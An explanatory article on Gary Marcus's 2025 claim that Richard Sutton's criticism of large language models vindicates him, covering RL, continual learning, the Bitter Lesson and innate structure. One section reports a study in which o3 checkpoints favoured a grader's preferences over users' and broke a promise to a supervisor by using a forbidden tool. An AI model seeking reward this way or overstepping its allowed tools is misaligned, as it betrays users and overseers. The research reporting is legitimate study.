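# Gary Marcus's claim that Richard Sutton's criticism of large language models vindicates him (2025)

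## The interview, Marcus's post and Sutton's reply

In September 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus announced that Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, had come to agree with his criticism of large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Sutton had just told an interviewer that these models imitate people, lack goals and do not learn from experience. Marcus, who had been criticising the models since 2019, took the remarks as a vindication. Sutton replied publicly and warmly. It is hard to judge how significant their agreement is, because they hold almost opposite views on how to build an intelligent machine. Marcus wants designers to build in a good deal of structure before learning starts, while Sutton wants them to build in as little as they can.

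### Marcus and Sutton

Marcus is a professor emeritus at New York University who founded and ran a machine learning company that Uber bought. In *Not on the Best Path*, an interview for *Communications of the ACM*, Leah Hoffmann introduced him as one of the best-known sceptics of generative AI. He mainly criticises scaling, the strategy of improving a model by giving it more data, more computing power and a larger network. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, a February article for *Fortune*, Marcus (2025) estimated the money behind scaling at around half a trillion dollars and argued that scaling alone had failed to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

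Sutton is a professor of computing science at the University of Alberta and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In *Richard Sutton*, the interview that set off the exchange, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel credited him with inventing many of the main techniques of reinforcement learning. One of them, temporal difference learning, deals with distant goals. A chess program, for example, keeps a running estimate of how likely it is to win. If capturing a piece raises the estimate, that rise immediately reinforces the capture, before the game ends. Sutton still works on this kind of learning, and by 2026 he and a former student had founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

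### The terms they use

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. What it learns is stored in its weights, numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed once people are using the model. In pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, the model predicts the next token in a passage written by a person, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. The procedure repeats this over trillions of tokens.

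In reinforcement learning (RL), a system acts, sees the result and adjusts its behaviour to obtain more reward. It doesn't need to be shown the right move, only given some measure of how well it did. By 2025 the leading laboratories were pretraining models and then training them further with RL, so the dispute is about which method should be the foundation.

Both men also talk about world models, which are internal representations that let a system predict what will happen, including the consequences of its own actions. Sutton uses the term in this strict sense. He told Patel that LLMs can predict what a person would say, and that this is different from predicting what will happen.

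Neurosymbolic AI, the approach Marcus favours, combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules, programs or search. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, for example, a language model suggests new points and lines to add to a geometry problem, and a rule-based engine works out what follows from them. Marcus (2024) names AlphaGeometry in the title of a July post, *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*. He pairs neurosymbolic AI with what he calls innate constraints, the structure a system has before it learns anything.

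### Why supporters of scaling counted Sutton as an ally

In *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay of about a page and a half, Sutton (2019) argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods that use ever cheaper computation eventually beat, by a large margin, methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. He named search and learning as two methods that seemed to scale without limit.

To people who built LLMs, the essay seemed to describe their own work. They had one simple training task, wrote no rules of grammar into the system, and got better results whenever they added computing power. Andrej Karpathy (2025), who once ran AI at Tesla and has worked twice for OpenAI, reported in *Animals vs Ghosts* that the essay had become "a bit of biblical text" among people who build the most advanced models. He said that researchers there routinely judge whether an idea is worth pursuing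 by asking whether it is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it improves automatically with added computation. They assumed that LLMs passed this test. Patel told Sutton that people had used the essay to justify scaling up LLMs.

Sutton had not offered them that justification himself; his readers applied his argument to large language models. His examples in 2019 were computer chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He mentioned language processing only in passing and large language models not at all, although well-known early ones already existed.

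### From the interview to the post

Sutton had publicly expressed doubts about LLMs before his interview with Patel. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), a National University of Singapore report dated 17 June, describes how he used a video of an infant crawling around a play area and examining toys. He argued that people generate new knowledge through this kind of experience and that LLMs cannot. In his view, a truly intelligent system would need data from experience, whereas an LLM has a static collection of text and images.

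Few people outside the field noticed, but more of them noticed the interview. Patel recorded it in Edmonton and released it on 26 September 2025, according to the podcast listing for *Richard Sutton* (2025). In his title and introduction, Patel said that the father of RL "thinks LLMs are a dead end". Sutton's own words, in the opening exchange, were that a system which tries to do without a goal is "starting in the wrong place". Patel argued the other side for much of the hour, proposing that an LLM could serve as the base on which a system later learns from experience, and he wrote afterwards that "some sparks flew". He also summarised what he thought was the strongest version of Sutton's position: LLMs cannot learn on the job, so however far developers scale them, the field will need a new architecture that can.

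Marcus responded on 26 or 27 September in his Substack newsletter. The headline began *Game over for pure LLMs* and went on to say that "even" Sutton had "gotten off the bus". By his own account, Marcus wrote the post in a rush. He said he had read a tweet "a few minutes ago" that summarised what Sutton "just said on a popular podcast", and that his jaw had nearly fallen off. He reproduced the tweet in the post but quoted nothing from the interview.

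The timing was awkward for Marcus as well as welcome, because he had been planning to criticize Sutton in an address at the Royal Society in London the following week. He had drafted two slides on *The Bitter Lesson*, one summarizing Sutton's ideas and the other critiquing them, and he included both in the post. There he called the essay "truly great" and urged his readers to read it, but also called it overstated and "fatally flawed". His paraphrase is harsher than the original. According to Marcus, Sutton said that progress in AI always came from scaling and never from hand engineering. Sutton's essay says that building in human knowledge "always helps in the short term", but that the gains level off.

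### What Marcus claimed

Marcus's post is mostly about people and only a little about machines. He makes four claims, and a reader can accept some without accepting the others.

Marcus begins by likening Sutton to himself, writing that one could "search and replace Sutton's name with mine, without changing a word". He was comparing his own years of newsletters with a tweet-length summary of a conversation that lasted about an hour. In a summary that short, two critics can sound the same even if they have quite different reasons for their views. Sutton's reasons come from reinforcement learning, a method on which Marcus puts less weight.

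Marcus concludes from the likeness that when the LLM camp has lost Sutton, "it's game over". His claim depends heavily on the word "pure" in his headline, which he did not define there. He uses "pure LLM" for a system that relies on a trained language model alone, without symbolic code, search or outside tools. Readers on the forum Hacker News, in a thread that the site frontpage reproduces, focused on the term. One thought that hardly anyone was still using a pure LLM in 2025, because products had long since added tool calls and extra reasoning steps. Another found it obvious that further innovations would come on top of LLMs, and someone replied that "pure LLMs" excludes anything "on top of LLMs". It is also unclear whether a model still counts as pure after reinforcement learning, which all the leading models had been through by then. On the narrowest reading, Marcus's verdict applied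 to a kind of system that few companies were selling.

The verdict also rests on Sutton's standing. His criticism of LLMs is awkward for anyone who had cited him in support of scaling them, but it is weaker evidence about what the models can do. Sutton might agree. Six months earlier, in *TURING AWARD WINNER Richard S. Sutton in Conversation with Cam Linke* (Sutton and Linke, 2025), a talk with the head of the Alberta research institute he advises, he said that "there are no authorities in science".

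Marcus then wrote that almost every major thinker in AI had come around to the critique of LLMs that he began presenting in 2019. He named three. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and pioneer of neural networks, had by Marcus's account fully come around by the end of 2022. Marcus wrote that Demis Hassabis, the Nobel laureate who runs Google DeepMind, "sees it now, too". The latest was Sutton, whom he called "the patron saint of scaling". Marcus added that practically the only people still pretending that scaling LLMs was enough were "grifters".

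Marcus is claiming both that these people now hold his view and that they used to hold a different one. Hacker News readers questioned both claims. One asked for sources on LeCun and Hassabis. Someone supplied links for LeCun, and someone else objected that LeCun was still publishing research on LLMs that month. The essayist who writes as Gwern argued that Sutton "was never really on the 'LLM bus' in the first place", because *The Bitter Lesson* doesn't mention language models and Sutton hadn't worked on LLMs since. That would mean Sutton had not changed his mind about them. Marcus's case against LLMs dates from 2019, but his criticism of neural networks in general is much older. In a follow-up of 18 October, *Game over. AGI is not imminent*, Marcus (2025) said he had been writing for nearly thirty years about distribution shift, the trouble that neural networks have with inputs unlike the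 ones they were trained on.

Marcus volunteered the last of the four claims, a qualification that he and Sutton "very much agree about the problems; less so about the solutions". Both stress the need for world models and the limits of pure prediction, but Sutton would put more weight on reinforcement learning, and Marcus on neurosymbolic approaches and innate constraints. "Maybe he's right, maybe I'm right," Marcus wrote, and he thought it "quite likely" that AI needs some of both. He argued that a small fraction of the money going into LLMs would be enough to find out, and that somebody should spend it.

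That passage is fair-minded, though the rest of the post reads as triumphant. It also concedes more than its tone suggests. Innate constraints are much the kind of thing Sutton's 2019 essay warned against, so the two men differ on more than emphasis.

### Sutton's reply

Sutton replied publicly, and news aggregators circulated his opening words, "You were never alone, Gary". Marcus added the reply to the end of his post, calling it an "astonishing and astonishingly gracious update". In October, Marcus wrote that Sutton had "thanked me for my critiques of LLMs and agreed". He dated the reply to September, which puts it no more than four days after the interview came out.

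Sutton did endorse Marcus's criticism of LLMs, and Marcus did not exaggerate this. But Marcus does not report that Sutton said anything in favour of neurosymbolic systems or innate constraints. The opening of Sutton's reply also fits poorly with the story of a conversion. Telling Marcus that he was never alone suggests that Sutton, or others like him, had already been critics for some time.

Karpathy responded to the interview in his essay of 1 October. He granted that Sutton had a point about how much human material goes into LLMs, but defended pretraining as a practical place to start. Patel returned to the interview on 4 October in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025). He said he now understood Sutton's perspective much better, but still held that learning by imitation complements reinforcement learning.

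In his October post, Marcus lists Sutton's thanks and agreement among five blows to the hope that LLMs would soon lead to AGI, with the comment "Seismic". The others include a paper by Apple researchers on the limits of reasoning models and the disappointing debut of OpenAI's GPT-5. Marcus does not mention his disagreement with Sutton about solutions, which he had set out plainly three weeks earlier.

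## Sutton's argument about goals, experience and learning after training

The tweet that Marcus read compressed an argument with several steps, some of which a reader can accept without the others. Sutton holds that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, that predicting text is not a goal, and that a system without a goal cannot tell a good output from a bad one. He concludes that imitating people does not give such a system a solid foundation. He also holds that the world is too big for anyone to teach a system in advance, so it has to keep learning while people use it, which LLMs don't do.

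### Text prediction as a goal

Sutton borrows his definition of intelligence from John McCarthy, a founder of AI, who described it as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He told Patel that without goals, you are just "a behaving system". Patel replied that LLMs do have the goal of predicting the next token. Sutton disagreed, arguing that a goal has to involve changing something outside the system, and that a model predicting incoming tokens has no influence on them.

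This accurately describes pretraining. People have already written the text, so the model's guess at one word doesn't change the next. Once the model is in use, people read its words and act on them, but pretraining did not score words by their effects.

Temporal difference learning does score moves by what follows from them. In the chess example, suppose the program puts its chance of winning from the present position, s, at 0.50. The capture leads to a new position, s′, where it puts the chance at 0.70. The program then computes an error:

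δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V is the estimated value of a position, r is any reward from the move, and γ is a discount that makes distant rewards count for less. The game isn't over, so r is 0. With γ at 1 (no discount), the error is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. The program corrects its earlier estimate by a fraction of that error, called the step size. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate for s rises by 0.02, to 0.52. The positive error also makes the program more likely to choose the capture next time. Each game ends with a real reward, say 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and over many games these rewards keep the estimates in line with actual results.

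Pretraining instead measures loss as −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token the writer used. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.70 cuts the loss from about 0.69 to about 0.36. Training adjusted the chess program's estimates of who would win towards later estimates and, eventually, the result, whereas pretraining adjusted the LLM's predictions towards what somebody wrote, whether or not it was true or helped the writer.

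In his follow-up for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that imitation learning and reinforcement learning (RL) differ only in degree. He called imitation "just short horizon RL", in which each episode lasts one token and the reward depends on how well the model predicted it. One can describe pretraining that way, but a one-token episode has no later state, so it lacks the term γV(s′), the discounted value of the next state, which connects an action to its distant consequences.

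Sutton and Karpathy also disagree about whether that method extends to long projects. Patel had asked Sutton about a founder who works for ten years before a company pays off. Sutton said that the same mechanism applies, with each bit of progress serving the same role as the captured piece. Karpathy didn't find this compelling and suspects that people manage such long projects by something other than reinforcement learning.

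### Imitation as a starting point

Patel's main proposal was that imitation gives a model a good "prior", a stock of reasonable first guesses that later experience can correct. Sutton rejected this, arguing that a prior is an initial belief about what is true, and that the LLM framework has no right output for such a belief to be about.

This is the weakest step in Sutton's argument. Even if pretraining has no standard of correctness of its own, it may leave something in the weights that helps once a standard exists. Patel's example was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where models trained with pretraining and then RL reached gold-medal level in 2025. In his follow-up, Patel argued that nobody knew how to get there by RL from scratch. A model that never produces a correct proof gets no reward to learn from.

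In a later interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy described seeing this happen in an early OpenAI project to train an agent to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent pressed keys more or less at random, and rewards were too rare for it to learn. Developers now train such agents on top of a language model, and Karpathy thinks the language model's representations have to come first.

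On the olympiad results, Sutton granted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics is closer to planning with known rules, whereas "the empirical world has to be learned". This distinction limits what the results show about acting in the physical world. It doesn't answer the objection to his claim about priors, because the models started from imitation and then pursued a goal with a clear standard of success. Sutton also answered that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice, an argument that depends on *The Bitter Lesson*.

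Patel and Sutton also disagreed sharply about how children learn. Patel thinks children learn a good deal by copying, and he cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic. Sutton accepted Henrich's account but called such learning a small addition to trial and error. Infants wave their hands and move their eyes, he said, and no one supplies the correct movements. His co-founder Khurram Javed later gave Sequoia Capital an example. If Javed moved his tongue and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does to say "Paris", he would make a different sound, so even a willing teacher can't supply the correct movements.

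Karpathy agreed that animals don't learn from labelled examples of what to do, but he objected to the idea that they start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it could never do if it began with random twitches. Evolution has already provided most of that ability. Karpathy called pretraining "our crappy evolution", a practical substitute for a process that engineers can't rerun.

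Patel, who had disagreed with Sutton in September, now took his side. He argued that the human genome, at about three gigabytes, is far too small to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution seems to supply a way of acquiring knowledge more than the knowledge itself. Karpathy accepted part of this. He said that pretraining both fills the network with facts and builds general procedures for solving problems, and that he would like to keep the procedures and remove many of the facts.

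A commenter on the LessWrong post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* thought that Sutton and Patel had talked past each other because Sutton's model of intelligence is the infant and Patel's is the scientist or engineer. That seems fair. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that animal learning is an inspiration and not a constraint, so facts about how squirrels learn can't show that the large language model approach fails.

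### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

If pretraining leaves a model without a goal, the RL that follows might supply one. A system with a goal should change its behaviour when the way to reach the goal changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for something close to this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 model that the company had saved at four points in one RL run, without safety training.

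They made copies of each version and trained the copies further on invented documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader, the automatic process that scores a model's answers during RL, preferred one style of Python code and that users preferred another. For a second copy, they swapped the preferences. If each copy then wrote in the style its documents said the grader preferred, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'. This tendency, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during the RL run. The results changed comparatively little when the documents instead described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and a fictional EU law.

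In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then faced a task it could not finish without that tool. The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time after training on documents that described a grader that rewarded finished tasks and a company leadership that wanted honesty. It did so 9% of the time after training on documents that reversed the two preferences. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the shorter account of the work, describes a late version that answered 4 when asked for a random odd number alongside stray data about a grader that rewarded even ones.

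These results are hard to describe without the word "goal". Sutton's claim that LLMs have no goals fits a model that has only been pretrained much better than one that has been through a long RL run. The goal that seems to emerge is not quite the one the developers wanted. However, the evidence comes from a single run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the increase was smaller and uneven on two of the four main coding tests. Højmark and colleagues also can't tell whether a model pursues reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

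In his follow-up, Patel set out Sutton's position as he now understood it. On that account, Sutton would reply that RL for LLMs still depends on people, because developers build "human furnished playgrounds" to teach skills they have chosen. Patel added that when the only reward comes at the end, a model learns roughly one bit from an episode that may run to tens of thousands of tokens. Sutton thinks an agent should learn mostly from everything it observes, by building a model of what its actions lead to, with reward as a small but crucial part.

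### A world too big to learn in advance

Sutton bases his case for learning after training on the big world hypothesis, which he and his colleagues in Alberta have discussed for years. According to this hypothesis, the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent can only approximate it roughly and must keep adjusting its approximations to the part of the world it is in. A new employee, for example, becomes useful by learning what a particular client likes and how a particular firm works. Nobody could have put all of this into the training data, because it concerns particular people rather than average ones. In 2026 Sutton called the hypothesis obvious, because the world includes many other agents and no agent can fully model another as complex as itself.

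Sutton and Javed used this idea against synthetic data, which developers generate by computer once they have used up human-written text. Sutton called relying on it "a big mistake", because the program that makes the data will always describe a small world. One of the Sequoia hosts objected that some self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulation and done well. Javed answered that engineers had to keep checking the simulator against real roads and correcting it, and that he would rather the agent did this itself.

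Building a larger model may not remove the difficulty. Earlier formal versions of the big world hypothesis set an explicit limit on the agent's capacity, which can be arbitrary. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a setting in which the agent is part of its environment, and this constrains the agent however large it is.

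All this supports the view that a system must adapt in use, but it doesn't show that the adaptation has to happen in the weights. Patel pointed out that a model working on a mathematics problem will often write that its approach was wrong and start again, which looks like learning within the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. Sutton answered that LLMs "will not be surprised by what happens next", meaning that an unexpected event changes nothing in them. Such an event does leave the weights unchanged, but it becomes part of the context and can affect what the model writes next. Karpathy thought Sutton hadn't fully responded to Patel's point, and noted that developers were also giving models memory files to carry notes from one session to the next.

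Patel later estimated that the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 retains about 0.07 bits per token of its training text but holds about 320 kilobytes per token in its context, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy compared the information in the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the context to working memory.

For Sutton that is not enough, because a network forms new concepts in its weights during pretraining, and he wants that to continue afterwards. Javed gave the example of people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet. A model can pick up a client's tastes from notes in its context window, but it is much less clear whether such notes can replace slow relearning of that kind.

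### Networks that keep training

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that an LLM's weights "never change" in use. Javed, sitting beside him, accepted that the coding company Cursor's Tab model, which completes code as a programmer types, was an exception, and that its Composer model probably was too. As he understood it, Cursor collects data from many thousands of users and then updates the model in one batch. He counted this as continual learning but thought it inefficient, since a user can't teach a private copy something specific.

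The batches matter because learning from one example at a time tends to damage what the network already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers had similarly told Patel in 2025 that the simplest approach, training a model further on everything it observes, doesn't work very well. He still thought a fairly simple fix was possible, such as letting the model decide when to train itself on new material.

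Networks can also lose their ability to learn new things, which is a problem even when they don't need to retain old knowledge. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, tested ordinary networks for this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of small tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each task, a network trained on 1,200 images and then classified 200 new ones. The tasks didn't get harder, so falling scores meant that the network was losing its ability to learn. On early tasks the networks classified up to 88% of the images correctly. By the 2,000th task they did little better than a simple linear network, and some did worse.

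The problem also occurred in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant-like robot got better at walking for about 3 million steps, then its performance collapsed. After 20 million steps it was failing every time, even though its environment had not changed. Many units in the networks had gone dormant or become too similar to one another.

The remedy is continual backpropagation, which trains the network in the usual way but also keeps a running measure of how much each unit contributes to the next layer. Now and then it replaces the least useful unit with a new one that has random incoming weights. The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so the swap doesn't disturb what the network already does. In one experiment, it replaced roughly one unit in a layer every 200 updates. Networks trained this way kept learning on the ImageNet tasks and outperformed those trained with any rival method.

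Dohare and colleagues concluded that gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights to reduce error, is not enough and that lasting learning needs a random element. This conclusion looks too strong, because in their own comparisons L2 regularisation, which only penalises large weights, kept networks improving over at least 5,000 of the ImageNet tasks. They did not test LLMs, because a systematic study would have needed many training runs costing millions of dollars each. The experiments give good reason to expect that a model that never stops training will have trouble learning, but they do not show when this would begin in an LLM.

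### Gradient descent and generalisation

Sutton also claimed that gradient descent does nothing to make a network generalise well. It finds a solution to the problems in the training data, but where several solutions fit and only some carry over to new cases, he saw nothing in the algorithm that picks out the good ones. If a model does generalise, he credited the researchers, who adjust things until it works.

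Patel objected that models had gone from struggling with basic sums to solving olympiad problems, and that coding agents were producing designs that programmers found less and less sloppy. Sutton answered that nobody really knows what LLMs have seen in training, which is a fair complaint about the evidence. He added that if a class of problems has only one solution, finding it doesn't count as generalisation. He could use these replies, along with the credit he gives to researchers, to explain away almost any success.

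The claim is also too sweeping mathematically. When a linear model has more weights than data points, many settings of the weights can fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the one with the smallest weights overall. So in at least this simple case, the algorithm does favour some solutions over others, though whether the favoured one generalises well depends on the problem.

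### Sutton's position in 2026

By 2026 Sutton sounded more generous about LLMs. He told Sequoia Capital, a venture firm with which he had been discussing investment that day, that they were "an amazing scientific breakthrough" in neural networks' use of language. He said fluent language is "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence", but gave no basis for the figure. He was annoyed that people treated this part as the whole.

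Javed went further, saying "We can do as much pre-training as we want" and that the one big disagreement was that the models stop learning afterwards. Sutton did not object, and said that prior knowledge and new learning "should be friends".

This is quite different from Sutton's remark in 2025 that LLMs were "starting in the wrong place". He objected then that LLMs begin by training without a goal, and he now objects that their training stops. The change is partly one of emphasis, because Sutton also told Patel in 2025 that starting with human knowledge was not necessarily bad in principle. Javed, not Sutton, said outright that pretraining was acceptable.

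Their practical advice has changed less than their tone. When asked whether their methods could make LLMs learn continually, Javed said yes, but not by adding them to an existing model. Oak Lab wants every weight to have its own step size, so that most weights barely change when the model learns from a new example, which preserves old knowledge. The network has to learn those step sizes along with everything else, so Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch.

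Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with this method and continual backpropagation, but he still hopes to combine the two well over the next couple of years. Javed expects the new approach to perform worse than existing models before it performs better, and he thinks the big laboratories won't pursue it for that reason, because they have products to sell.

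## Innate structure and the Bitter Lesson

Sutton expects LLMs to give way to systems that learn from experience, and bases this partly on the history of AI. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which supporters of scaling adopted, he argued from that history that researchers should build only general methods of discovery into machines. A year earlier, Marcus had argued almost the reverse. He thinks machines need rich innate structure before they learn anything.

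### Sutton's reading of history

Sutton starts from the falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power will stay the same, in which case using their own knowledge of a problem would be one of the few ways to improve their results. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it start to perform better.

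He gives four cases. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching deeply through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Twenty years later search also succeeded in Go, where programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, entrants that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. In computer vision, researchers first wrote programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes, and later got much better results from neural networks.

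Sutton sees the same four steps recur in AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system. This helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying. Progress then levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even hold it back. Finally, a breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which applies more computation to search and learning.

Sutton expects the pattern to continue because he thinks the world's endless complexity makes the contents of minds endlessly complex too. He argues that researchers should therefore stop looking for simple ways to represent space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, and build in only "meta-methods" that can find such things. "We want AI agents that can discover like we can," he wrote, rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered.

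Many readers have taken the Bitter Lesson to mean that scale is all you need. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, calls this the "hard" reading and doubts that many language researchers hold it. On her "soft" reading, approaches that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches that rely on computation. The soft reading is much closer to Sutton's text. In 2026, Sutton told Sequoia Capital that he had recently tried to put the lesson into 26 words on X. As he recalled, the post warned against being distracted by human knowledge and recommended learning methods that scale with computation. He added that "you need fancy algorithms", provided that they scale. If the hard reading were right, his own work on continual backpropagation would be pointless.

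Sutton told Patel that the Bitter Lesson was an empirical observation about seventy years of research and didn't have to apply to the next seventy.

The history behind the Bitter Lesson is also less tidy than it looks. Michael Nielsen, who describes himself as an interested outsider to the field, went back to an account of Deep Blue by three of its builders. At its peak the machine evaluated about 200 million positions a second, using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. One feature, which was critical in the second game of the 1997 match, gave a rook about half the usual credit for an open file if the pawn in its way might be able to capture an enemy pawn. Nielsen concludes that Deep Blue was a hybrid, a triumph of chess expertise as well as of search.

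Nielsen also complains that Sutton doesn't say when the methods he calls "ultimately" most effective will become so. He guesses, admittedly without evidence, that the methods that later produced the best chess programs would have lost to Deep Blue in 1997. Sutton could likewise be right about what will eventually replace LLMs and still offer no guidance on what to build for the next ten years.

### Marcus's formula and his ten primitives

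Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, put the question of built-in structure into a formula:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate forms of representation, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be close to zero. It might start with only a rule for adjusting weights in response to reward, and would have to get everything else from experience.

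No working system is quite that blank. Marcus cites the No Free Lunch theorem, a mathematical result that no learning algorithm is best for every problem. Any algorithm generalises in its own way, so a can't be zero, and he cites a similar result for r. The dispute is therefore about how much to build in and of what kind. Sutton is happy to build in algorithms. The agent he described to Patel has four parts: a policy for choosing actions, a value function, a perception component and a model of what actions lead to. In Marcus's terms these are mostly a, while Sutton wants to keep r and k small.

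Marcus wants a good deal more of both. He drew up a list of ten candidates for a debate with Yann LeCun in October 2017, taking some from his own book *The Algebraic Mind* and others from the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's research on infants:

- representations of objects
- structured representations like those of algebra
- operations over variables, which apply to anything one puts in the variable's place
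- a distinction between types and tokens, such as dogs in general and one particular dog
- ways to represent sets, places, routes, obstacles and individuals that persist over time
- a way to represent affordances, the uses that an object offers
- the continuity of things in space and time
- causality
- translational invariance, the ability to treat a pattern as the same wherever it appears
- the ability to weigh costs against benefits

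When the moderator pressed him, LeCun said that none of the ten needed to be innate. Marcus decided that the list was too short, and that he should have included time and perhaps the ability to infer other people's intentions.

Sutton's essay doesn't mention Marcus, but it directly conflicts with his position. Sutton warned against building in ideas of space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries. Marcus's list includes objects, places and routes, and translational invariance, which is a symmetry. He adds intentions, which concern other agents, as an afterthought.

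Translational invariance is awkward for Sutton's argument. Vision networks commonly get it from convolution, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so that a pattern learned in one corner is recognisable in another. Engineers build convolution into the network, and Sutton acknowledges in his essay that modern vision networks use it along with "certain kinds of invariances". He could fairly answer that these networks have far less built in than their predecessors did, but his own example of success still includes some of the built-in structure he advises against. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained more broadly in *A Better Lesson* that Sutton counts the human ingenuity a method saves and ignores the ingenuity it requires elsewhere.

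Marcus relies heavily on evidence about children and animals. In a 1999 experiment, he and his colleagues found that seven-month-old infants could learn an abstract pattern, such as the ABB of "la ta ta", and recognise it in syllables they had not heard in training. This is good evidence that people can handle abstract patterns very early in life. It does not settle whether a machine must start with the same ability, which Marcus called an open empirical question in 2018.

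### Copying binary numbers

Marcus's most concrete argument for operations over variables comes from a small problem in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). He describes training a multilayer perceptron, a basic kind of neural network, to copy four-digit binary numbers. The training examples are 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100, each paired with itself. A person soon sees that the rule is to repeat the input. The network typically copies new numbers such as 1100 and 0110 correctly. But every training example ended in 0, and when the network is given 1111, it answers 1110.

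The arithmetic of training explains the mistake. Suppose that y is the network's estimate of the probability that the last digit of the output should be 1, and t is the correct digit. In a standard set-up, training changes each weight w leading into that output by

Δw = −η(y − t)h

where h is the activity of the unit that the weight comes from and η is the step size. For the last digit, t is 0 in every example, so training only ever pushes the output towards 0. The outputs for the other three digits do learn to copy, but they have their own weights, and nothing they learn carries over. There is a matching problem at the input. A weight changes in proportion to the signal passing through it, and the last input digit is always 0, so the weights leading from it stay at their random starting values. The network has had no chance to learn what a 1 in that position means.

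Marcus reports that adding hidden layers, or more units to them, doesn't help the network. A programmer would avoid the problem by writing f(x) = x. The variable x stands for any input, so the instruction works for numbers nobody has tried. He concludes that robust AI needs such variables and operations.

The example does show that a learner needs some built-in preference. The rule "copy all four digits" fits the training data, but so does "copy three digits and then write 0", and nothing in the examples favours the first. Sutton would probably agree with the diagnosis, since he told Patel that nothing in gradient descent makes a network generalise well. He wants algorithms that learn to generalise well.

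It is less clear that the solution has to be symbolic. A network that applied the same weights to each digit, as convolution does across an image, could learn from the first three positions how to copy a digit, and would then get the fourth right too. Sharing weights in this way would be innate structure, which supports Marcus's general point, but it would not require explicit symbols. Marcus grants in the paper that people can devise any number of fixes for this one problem, and that success depends heavily on how they represent it. But he claims that only operations over variables are known to solve the problem in general.

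### AlphaZero and MuZero

Both men have claimed support from the same Google DeepMind game-playing programs. The first, AlphaGo, beat the best human players at Go. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), it initially learned from human games, and its designers also gave it some handmade features of Go positions. AlphaGo Zero used neither and played better. AlphaZero then used a single algorithm for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it started from random play, given only the rules of each game, and reached a superhuman level in all three within 24 hours.

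AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. For any position, the network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. The search uses those estimates to explore sequences of moves, and it usually finds a better move than the network would alone. The network then trains on the moves the search chose and on the results of the games, which improves the next round of search.

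Sutton told Patel that AlphaZero improved on AlphaGo because it used no human knowledge and "just went from experience". In 2026 he said the result had made him feel vindicated, though he acknowledged that it "could have gone either way" because prior knowledge can help.

Marcus noted that DeepMind's programmers still supplied the tree search, the rules and the layout of the board, and arranged the convolutional layers to suit that layout. AlphaGo Zero also had a sampling procedure that used the Go board's rotations and reflections. DeepMind left the procedure out for chess, where a rotated position is not equivalent to the original, and Marcus presumed that people made that choice from their knowledge of the games.

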